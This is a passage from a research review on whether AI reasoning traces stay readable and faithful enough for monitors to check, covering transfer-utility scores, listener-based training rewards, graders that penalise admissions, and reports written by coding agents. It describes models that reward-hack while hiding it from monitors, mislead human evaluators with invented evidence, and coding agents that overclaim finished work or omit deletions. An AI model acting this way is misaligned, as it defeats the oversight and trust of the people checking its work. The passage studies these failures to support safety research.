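Roytburg and colleagues call what this test measures "transfer utility". They collected 84,396 traces from their 12 models on competition mathematics, logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science questions. For problems that all the large models had solved, they gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on. Each time, the small model could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering.

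The main score is the small models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points:

$$U = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Here *X* is the set of cut-off points, from 2% to 100% of the trace, and μ(*x*) is the share of right answers after the small model reads the first *x* percent. Suppose the model reads 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a trace. If it answers correctly from 40% onwards, the trace scores 0.8. If the trace skips a step and the model answers incorrectly until it reads the stated answer at the end, the trace scores 0.2.

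A trace that opened with the answer would score 1 without showing any work. The researchers therefore added another score, which measures how widely the points of first success are spread:

$$S = \frac{-\sum_{x} h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

where *h*(*x*) is the share of traces on which the small model first succeeds at point *x*. If it always succeeds at the first point, *S* is 0. With the five points above, if it first succeeds at 40% on half of the traces and at 80% on the other half, *S* is about 0.43. The researchers also recalculated *U* using only the text before the right answer first appeared. The models stayed in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order.

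The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 on *U*. Magistral-Small, whose traces were among the shortest, came last. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on *U* and joint third on accuracy, so an accurate model's traces can transfer well, but Kimi-K2-Thinking's were long and repetitive. Longer traces generally transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. Adjusting for length left the ranking broadly similar, so length doesn't fully explain the differences.

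### Whether transfer helps a weak monitor

Finishing a trace is a different task from checking one, so Roytburg and colleagues tested whether the two are related by asking small models to judge whether complete traces were right. Some of the wrong traces contained natural mistakes. In others, a larger model had planted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion. The table shows how closely *U* tracked the precision of one monitor, Phi-3-Mini, on the planted errors. Precision is the share of flagged traces that were wrong.

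| Questions | Rank correlation between *U* and precision | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAT logic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Graduate science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

In mathematics, the monitor also caught more of the errors when it read traces from models with high transfer. On the LSAT questions, the only improvement was fewer false alarms. In science, controlling for length removed the apparent benefit, and on natural mistakes the relationship was negative. The researchers suggest that a small monitor can redo arithmetic but can't work out a scientific fact it never learned. The interaction between clarithromycin and colchicine is such a fact, so transfer is least informative about the kind of step that the medical example depends on.

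These are correlations across 12 models that differ in many ways. A thorough style could make a trace easy to continue and easy to check, without either causing the other. Roytburg and colleagues say they have not shown that improving transfer would improve monitoring. They also found that three reward models, which developers use to score outputs in training, hardly reflected transfer on problems that every model had solved. A developer who wants transfer would probably have to reward it directly.

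### Rewarding agreement

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, did this with a method called REMUL. The model in training, called the speaker, writes a trace and an answer. A program cuts the trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three other models, the listeners, continue from each cut. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine answers that match its own:

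$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbb{1}[\,a_{ij} = a\,]$$

where *a* is the speaker's answer and *a*<sub>ij</sub> is listener *i*'s answer after cut *j*. A speaker whose wrong answer persuades all the listeners gets 9, and one whose right answer persuades them only four times gets 4.

The speakers were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The listeners were those two models and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, so they were about as capable as the speakers, not weaker. After training each speaker on agreement, the researchers trained it to give correct answers. This stage counted only the tokens of the final answer, so it did not directly reward any change in the trace.

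To measure faithfulness, they added a hint to each question in the form of a user's guess at the answer, much like the cues in the length experiments. They then checked whether the speaker credited the hint when it changed the speaker's answer. They also had another model rate legibility, using the method of Emmons and colleagues. The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning questions.

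| Training | Accuracy (%) | Changed answers that credited the hint (%) | Rated legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.3 | 65.9 | 93.2 |
| Agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 94.7 |
| Right answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 91.1 |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 94.1 |

Rewarding agreement alone made the model credit hints more often but solve fewer problems. Combining both aims in a single reward didn't help with either, but training for them in separate stages improved both. Phi-4 improved similarly under REMUL, gaining 2.5 points in crediting hints and 1.5 in accuracy.

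The gains depended on the choice of listeners. With one randomly chosen listener each time, accuracy fell slightly below the original model's on both sets of questions, and most of the gain in crediting hints disappeared. Using three copies of the speaker as listeners kept the gain in accuracy but lost most of the gain in crediting hints. A speaker may learn habits that suit one particular listener, and a varied group of listeners would make those habits less useful.

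After REMUL training, Qwen3-14B's traces were 1 to 8% shorter on three sets of questions and 3% longer on the fourth. Phrases that signal backtracking, such as "Wait", fell from about 4.2 to 3.8 per trace. Length penalties had cut some traces by more than half, so REMUL put far less pressure on the model to drop anything.

### How much the gains show

REMUL is evidence that a reward for being easy to follow doesn't have to make traces less faithful, but its gains are small. One set had 120 questions, so the 2.6-point gain in crediting hints is about three answers at most. A program detected credit by looking for certain words, and results on such tests depend heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of the cases where they had influenced it, while an earlier study found 39%. Likely reasons for the higher figure include more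 explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Using the same test before and after training avoids part of this problem, but the gain also depended on the training questions. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on questions from one of the test subjects, accuracy on that subject rose by 7.7 points, but the model credited hints less often than before training.

The legibility ratings add little, because Emmons and colleagues found that a trace can lose an important step and still get a high rating. In a more useful test, the researchers stopped the speaker partway through its trace and made it answer immediately. On three of the four sets of questions, the model trained with REMUL needed more of its trace to answer correctly than the original had. It should have needed less if it had learned to earn reward by stating the answer early, so this simplest way of gaming the reward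 is unlikely. The test doesn't show whether decision-relevant steps survived, since the researchers didn't compare which steps the traces contained before and after training.

### What a listener can do without

A listener can also finish a trace by working out the missing part itself. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models fixed roles. Stronger models provided traces, and weaker ones received them in stages. The receivers had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other.

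On competition mathematics, receivers that had to answer immediately mostly copied. In 94.5% of the cases where they eventually succeeded, they first did so only after the right answer had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared. On logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, receivers that could keep reasoning had seen, on average, only 38% of the correct parts when they first solved the whole puzzle. On questions that mostly test knowledge, some receivers did well without a trace. A partial trace clearly helps, but success doesn't show that it contained all the necessary steps.

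The colchicine example shows which omissions a transfer reward would discourage. Suppose the right answer is azithromycin. The listeners read only the part of the trace before the cut, and they will recommend clarithromycin unless that part includes a warning against it or names azithromycin.

| What the speaker does | What the listeners recommend | Reward for agreement | Reward for listeners' right answers |
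|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out the interaction check | azithromycin | high | high |
| Does the check silently | clarithromycin | low | low |
| Skips the check and recommends clarithromycin | clarithromycin | high | low |
| Opens with "azithromycin" and gives no reason | azithromycin | high | high |

Both rewards discourage the speaker from leaving a check out of its trace, but rewarding agreement alone, as in the first stage of REMUL, fully rewards a speaker that ignores the danger when its listeners ignore it too. This could be one reason training on agreement alone lowered accuracy, although Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Neither reward penalizes a speaker that names the right drug without giving a reason.

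The table changes if the listeners already know about the interaction, because they will recommend azithromycin whether or not the speaker writes out the interaction check. The reward then no longer favors keeping the step. A developer would therefore need listeners that lack the knowledge the eventual reader lacks. Listeners as capable as the speaker, like those in REMUL, are a poor substitute for a hurried person or a small monitor.

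Monitors may also rely on a trace's conclusion without checking the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitors correctly located an error in 26% of cases when they read a whole trace, but in 20% when they had to judge each step before seeing the conclusion. The second condition was harder in other ways, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the conclusion. Still, it suggests that monitors that seem to follow a trace may not have checked its steps.

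### Rewarding a right answer from the reader

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used the reward in the last column of the table. They cut traces from the speaker, Qwen2.5-7B, at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and a frozen 3-billion-parameter model continued from there. The speaker earned 1 point if this weaker model reached the right answer, only 0.1 for a right answer of its own, and a separate reward for correct formatting.

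With the transfer reward, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.0% to 77.0%, slightly above the 76.2% from ordinary training. The answers also became more consistent. The most common of 64 answers to each problem was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% after ordinary training. The effect on single answers varied between models, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the transfer reward (45.0%) than without it (50.0%).

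Towards the end of ordinary training, the weaker model became worse at continuing the traces, although the speaker's accuracy held steady. The transfer reward prevented this decline, but Roytburg and colleagues point out that the work didn't show how the reward affected legibility.

### Writing one solution with two models

In tandem training, the weaker model helps write the solution. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) paired a model in training, the senior, with a frozen junior. After each word, a program tossed a coin to decide which model would write the next. The senior learned only from solutions that ended in the right answer, so it had to write text that the junior could continue without reaching a wrong answer.

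West and colleagues used school mathematics problems and a senior that had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation the junior didn't use. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's solutions containing this notation fell from 99% to 0%, while the senior stayed more accurate than the junior. The notation was worth removing because it only repeated calculations already in the sentence. But the reward depends only on whether the pair succeeds, so this training would do nothing to preserve a hard check if the junior couldn't use it and the pair usually succeeded without it.

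*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to competition mathematics. The senior and junior both started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and only the senior was trained. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct when the senior worked alone and when the two models took turns writing whole steps.

| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior | Share of performance kept |
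|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem senior performed almost as well when it shared the work as when it worked alone, and the small difference between the two seniors working alone is well within the margin of error. The tandem senior therefore showed little or no legibility tax, unlike the prover in OpenAI's experiment. It also used more phrases that connect one step to the next, while the ordinary senior produced more headings and bold labels.

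Jiao and colleagues warn that success doesn't prove the junior understood the senior. The two might have divided the work, corrected each other's errors or reasoned partly independently. They had the models switch at words during training because switching only at the ends of sentences or paragraphs would have let the senior keep control by never ending one.

Their other measure of legibility can improve when a trace omits information the junior lacks. They calculated how well the junior could predict each token of the senior's trace, and found the tokens 8.6% less surprising to it after tandem training than after ordinary training. But a junior that had never learned of the colchicine interaction would find a warning about it hard to predict, so deleting the warning would improve the score.

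In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles by training a weak model to steer a stronger one, with the two models alternating segments of reasoning. Their goal was higher accuracy, not a trace that a monitor could check.

### Rewards for relying on the trace

Some researchers have tried to reward faithfulness without a second reader, by checking whether the model depends on its own trace. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak up or stay silent. The reward was

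$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where *d* is 1 if finishing the trace leads to a different decision from cutting it short, and 0 otherwise.

The bonus brought no measurable improvement. The main score for decision quality was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for correct decisions alone and 0.549 with the bonus, but repeated training runs differed from each other by more than these scores do. The model's reliance on its trace, which the bonus was meant to increase, didn't rise either.

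Mendi and Bent's explanation is that cutting the trace removes reasons and also pushes this model back towards how it behaves without reasoning. Without reasoning, it speaks up almost every time, including at 99% of the moments when it should stay silent. When the researchers replaced the missing reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. The bonus could therefore reward a model for needing some text before its decision, whatever the text contained. This result comes from one task and one small model, but any reward based on cutting a trace could have the same flaw.

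In a broader comparison, *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that similar rewards did harm. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number puzzles. Two of the rewards gave extra credit for right answers when removing steps changed the answer or made it less likely. The average trace shrank from 1,890 tokens under ordinary training to 350 with one reward and 316 with the other. A grader found that 41% and 31% of the steps in these shorter traces were informative, compared with 52% under ordinary training, and fewer than a third of the shorter traces explicitly derived their answer.

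Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information, which made its answers closer to guesses, and guesses change easily when part of the trace is removed. The rewards were meant to make the reasoning matter more, and they did not penalize length. This result is the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that a reward intended to improve reasoning traces can remove useful information from them.

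One of the other rewards, which resembles REMUL's, checks whether a second model given the trace reaches the same answer with and without the question. After training with this reward, the model acknowledged hints in 13.3% of the cases where they had changed its answer, down from 20.2% before training. The model was smaller than those in REMUL, and the hints and the way of judging acknowledgement were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But this drop makes it harder to assume that REMUL's gains would appear elsewhere.

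Yu and colleagues' own method shuffles the reasoning steps without deleting any, and rewards a correct answer if the shuffle makes it less likely. Traces stayed at 1,762 tokens, accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles improved, and acknowledgement of hints rose to 34.0%. The model's sycophancy score also rose, from 0.106 to 0.218. If that score is the share of questions on which the model followed the hint, then it followed hints without saying so on about 8% of questions before training and 14% afterwards, even though it acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed.

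Rewarding the admission directly could carry a similar risk. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a reward that is highest when something inserted into the prompt changes the model's answer and the model admits this in its trace. A model gets no reward when the insertion doesn't influence it, so it could raise its reward by letting insertions change its answer more often and admitting it.

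## When graders mark down what a trace admits

Few developers reward a model for admitting something in its reasoning trace, and a grader is more likely to lower the trace's score because of what the model admits in it. This puts pressure on the trace's content, while a length penalty or a reward for plain wording puts pressure on its form, meaning how the model writes a fact down.

In the pharmacy example, the model used 27 words to explain that it was setting aside a low kidney test result because the test was eleven months old. It could have written "I ignore a low kidney test from eleven months ago", which is ten words. Suppose one grader deducts 0.001 points per word, and a second grader deducts the same amount plus 0.2 points for any sign that the model ignored a warning.

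| What the trace says about the kidney test | Deduction for length | Deduction for length and content |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 0.027 | 0.227 |
| The short sentence | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A trace that doesn't mention the test scores highest with both graders, so training on form can remove that fact too. But better writing recovers most of the points the first grader deducts and hardly any of those the second deducts. If mentioning the test helps the model reach the right answer often enough to earn 0.02 points, training keeps the short sentence under the first grader but removes it under the second.

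### When a clarity score punishes a fact

Asking only for clarity can still put pressure on a trace's content, because what a passage reports can itself be confusing. A model may find that two medical guidelines disagree, or that its first two methods gave different answers, and no rewording will make that as comfortable to read as a trace in which everything agrees. If the grader lowers the clarity score because the passage left it uneasy or unsure, it penalises the model for reporting the disagreement. The small verifier in the colchicine example penalised content in this way when it marked down a claim it couldn't evaluate.

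A grader may also mark down worrying passages that are clearly written. "I will ignore this warning" is a clear sentence, but a grader that is meant to reward careful work may score it below a vaguer one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters put similar pressure on chatbots by rewarding fluent, confident answers and marking down answers that admit uncertainty. The paper bases this on an argument about how companies collect ratings, not on an experiment.

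A developer can test whether a grader marks down an admission by giving it pairs of equally well-written traces, only one of which contains the admission. A grader that scores only form should give both nearly the same score, apart from a small deduction for the extra words.

What the model learns also depends on whether the behaviour it admits to earns more reward than honest work. Suppose honest attempts at a hard programming task earn 0.4 points on average, while a program that exploits a gap in the tests earns 1. Exploiting a flaw to earn reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. If the grader deducts 0.7 points when the trace mentions the hack, an admitted hack earns 0.3, less than the honest average, but an unmentioned hack still earns 1. A larger deduction wouldn't change this, because it would still apply only to hacks the trace mentions. OpenAI found in 2025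 that penalising a model for stating an intention to misbehave can teach it to hide the intention without ending the behaviour.

### Google's training run

In a training run that Google has since reported, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released.

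Google reported three changes between the start and end of training, each measured on a different base:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often traces used terms related to hacking | fell by 61% |
| How often solutions had features associated with reward hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the trace didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes, and the third is a share of all hacks. The 61% measures the model's vocabulary, not how many shortcuts it took or admitted. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number then rose 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. Acknowledged hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled from 11 to 46.

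A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the model had improved a lot, even though it was hacking more. A monitor that read each trace properly would have done better, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, but the share of hacks the monitor missed would have tripled.

In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the earlier drop in such talk, though it comes from one pair of runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made hacking itself more common, because the comparison was about what the traces said. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

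The missing statements mattered because a reader who learned that a program had exploited the tests would reject it. So this is a case of training that removed what a monitor most needed to see. But it is evidence about a grader that penalized those admissions, not about training for simpler traces, because nothing in the run rewarded shorter or clearer ones.

### Other accidents

Other companies have made similar mistakes, with less visible effects. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had scored the reasoning traces of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would make traces less monitorable, and still aims not to grade them.

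Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's post before it was published. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI changed the post to address Redwood's most important criticisms. Redwood has been harsher about Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well.

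Showing a trace to a grader doesn't necessarily put pressure on the trace's content. A grader that checks whether an answer is polite may give the same score whatever the trace admits. In Google's run, the grader was checking for shortcuts, so it had a direct reason to lower the score when a trace mentioned one. This could explain why Google found a large effect and OpenAI didn't. The models could also differ in how much they can control what they write in their traces. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's.

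Hiding the trace from the grader may not be enough either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising only a model's outputs can still make its traces less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

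### What human approval rewarded

Before reasoning models became common, developers mostly trained chatbots on human approval. People compared or rated outputs, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and developers trained the chatbot to raise its predicted rating. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this made answers better or only more convincing. Unlike the sneaky prover in OpenAI's later rounds of training against a verifier, their models were not told to mislead.

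In the first task, a reading comprehension test, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage.

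The second task was programming, with a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with experience in Python then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
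|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing between the two answers. They tried just as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The problem was what the reward measured, because when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

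Training changed the outputs differently in the two tasks. In the reading task, the original model often contradicted itself when it was wrong, for example by starting in favour of answer A and finishing in favour of B. These contradictions made the text confusing, but evaluators could use them as a warning that the answer was wrong. Training removed the contradictions without correcting the answers, leaving wrong arguments that were more consistent and whose logical errors were harder to spot.

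Much of the harm, however, came from what the model added. It picked out favourable fragments of the passage and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it used made-up statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests more than on understanding the code. Wrong programs could now pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The reward in the programming task did not include readability, which is an important limit on what the study shows about clarity. Including readability in the reward might have helped the evaluators.

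*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found the same gap between approval and accuracy. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase, but it also made misleading language more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering by 4.1%. Paltering, which rose the least, is the closest of the four to omission because it means misleading people with true statements, usually by leaving out whatever would correct the impression.

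### Omission when no grader reads the trace

Both Wen and colleagues' study and the Google case involved a grader that judged the text a reader would see. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, removed that pressure. They trained three models, with up to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that depended only on the final output. For each of three tasks, one copy of the model received a reward that matched the instructions, and another received a reward for something else:

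- The instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, but the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini.
- The model had to write a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models with the wrong reward were hacking 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that saw the question and the trace, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the first task, models planned in their traces to stay within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some of the programming runs, the trace shrank to phrases such as "Output code", although nothing rewarded brevity. A stronger monitor helped only a little, and it didn't help at all in the second task,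 where the traces rarely discussed which company's model had written a response.

Nothing penalised these models for mentioning what they were doing, but they also gained little by it, because they could earn the reward without writing down what it favoured. In the earlier sum *a* + *v* − *c*, all three terms were close to zero. So a silent hack does not by itself show that a grader marked down the admission, which is why Google's comparison run matters.

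Yan and Hewitt's remedy was to make the statement useful. Another model examined outputs that had earned high and low rewards and described what the reward seemed to favour. The researchers then restarted training with this description in half of the prompts, and taught the model to produce the resulting traces without the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacks, and developers didn't have to know in advance what kind to look for. However, models still hacked 79% of the time, and the monitor raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the second task.

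### Pressure on form alone

None of these studies rewarded clarity while leaving content alone. The closest test used prompts rather than traces. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) searched for prompts that earned a high reward, and many of them openly told the model to hack. It then shortened those prompts to see whether the instruction to hack would disappear while the behaviour remained.

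Shortening the prompts mostly didn't hide the hack. In every setting, the researchers could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and a monitor recognised the hack as often as before. In one word game, every prompt that kept at least 44% of its original length still stated the hack. On questions that tempted the model to flatter a user, every prompt still stated the hack unless the researchers had deleted the whole prompt.

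A shortened prompt has to keep the instruction that produces the behaviour. A trained model can carry the behaviour in its weights, so its trace may not need to mention it. Pressure on the trace's form, such as its length, can then remove the mention even if no grader penalises its content. In the length experiments of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, many of the medical cues disappeared from the traces this way, but the users' political opinions stayed. A grader that penalises an admission, by contrast, discourages it however briefly the model writes it.

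## What models leave out of the summaries they write for readers

Developers can give readers a separate summary instead of training the reasoning trace to be simpler. If the summary omits a step, the trace may still contain it, so a researcher who has both can compare them. But a summary can't restore a step that the model never wrote down.

### Why users see only a summary

When OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of each reasoning trace instead of the raw trace. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring among the reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the traces for signs of manipulation, for example, so it didn't want to train them to follow its policies or please users. It also didn't want to show users untrained traces. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had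 disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

The competitive reason is partly to prevent distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three other AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. A rival with full traces could also copy how the model reasons.

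OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all withhold raw traces from developers who pay to use their models, although they charge for every hidden token. OpenAI provides a summary only if the developer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default and warns that a summary may be empty. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and most of the company's recent models return one only if the developer turns it on. Anthropic used to show users most traces in full. A comment in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes the company's documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, according to which about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary.

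Some of the omissions are deliberate. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers who run its downloadable models not to show users the raw trace, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends a summarizer that blocks harmful content, as OpenAI's own products do. In Anthropic's chat product, the visible reasoning sometimes stops partway because a safety system has flagged it, and the user sees a message saying the rest isn't available.

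Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Outside readers can't easily check this because they receive the full trace only in encrypted form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries, and that one summary of a math solution covered only the formatting of the answer.

### What coding agents put in their reports

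A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project. When it finishes, it writes a report, which the programmer often reads instead of following each step. The software around the agent logs every action, so researchers can check the report against a record the agent didn't write.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans agents stated along the way, the actions they took and the reports they wrote in 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 actions. They sorted the steps in each kind of record into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

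If *n* is the number of logged actions and *m* the number that some claim in the report refers to, omission is

$$\text{Om} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

A second measure, repair, shows whether the report looks more like the plan *P* than like the log *L*:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here |*R*| is the number of steps in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order. Repair is positive if the report is closer to the plan and negative if it is closer to the log.

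Suppose a program gives up too early when the network is slow, and an agent has to fix it:

| Record | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Plan | read the settings, edit the settings, run the tests |
| Log | read the settings, run the tests, delete a folder, read a second file, read a third file, edit the settings |
| Report | read the settings, edited the settings, ran the tests |

The report covers three of the six actions, so omission is 0.5. It shares three steps in order with the plan but only two with the log, so repair is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. Every claim in the report is true, yet a programmer would wrongly conclude that the tests had checked the fix. The report also leaves out the folder deletion. If it mentioned the deletion instead of the first reading, omission would still be 0.5, because the measure weights every action equally.

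In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that some omission is inevitable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Their method also guarantees high omission for short reports, because each claim can match only one action, even a claim such as "I updated all twelve test files". A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, which makes omission at least 0.93. The median was 0.949, so the figure mostly reflects how short the reports are.

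The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score as well, because a correct list of four actions from a log of 59 would score only 0.13. They also told the model not to guess, whereas a programmer could assume that an agent had read a file before editing it.

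Reports generally didn't resemble the plan more than they resembled the log, and median repair was exactly zero. But the more the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains any sequence of steps the report shares with the plan, so repair can't be positive. The highest possible repair increases as the log departs from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. Pairing each session with a report from an unrelated session would show how large the effect is.

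They also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported, but reported that the measure failed. A model judged the claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log. When the researchers judged 99 of these claims themselves, they agreed with the model on 56%, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the researchers only 36%. One report, for example, contained the claim that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the text of the test files. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported.

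The logs contained 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting shared history. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how many of these the agents mentioned, or whether agents omitted them more often than other actions. That count would be more useful than the overall omission rate. An omission rate of 0.9 could be good editing if agents mention nearly all their deletions. But if a report mentioned four of 59 actions at random, a deletion would have about a 7% chance of appearing, and programmers wouldn't learn about most deletions.

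### Reports on unfinished work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The omission matters because someone deciding whether to rely on the review needs to know that it was incomplete. The overclaiming runs were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted than runs that covered every file.

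*AgentSWE* (2026) found that mistakes in reports favoured the agent. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. One of the nine left out four regressions (cases where the delivered version did worse than before) that the agent itself had recorded. The numbers are small, but carelessness alone should sometimes lead an agent to report a failure that didn't happen.

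*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. This is a sensible way to find false claims, but it will miss many omissions because a user first has to suspect that something is wrong.

### Conditions that disappear from research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models keep the limits on a study's conclusions. They analysed 4,900 summaries by ten models. The originals were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of the following:

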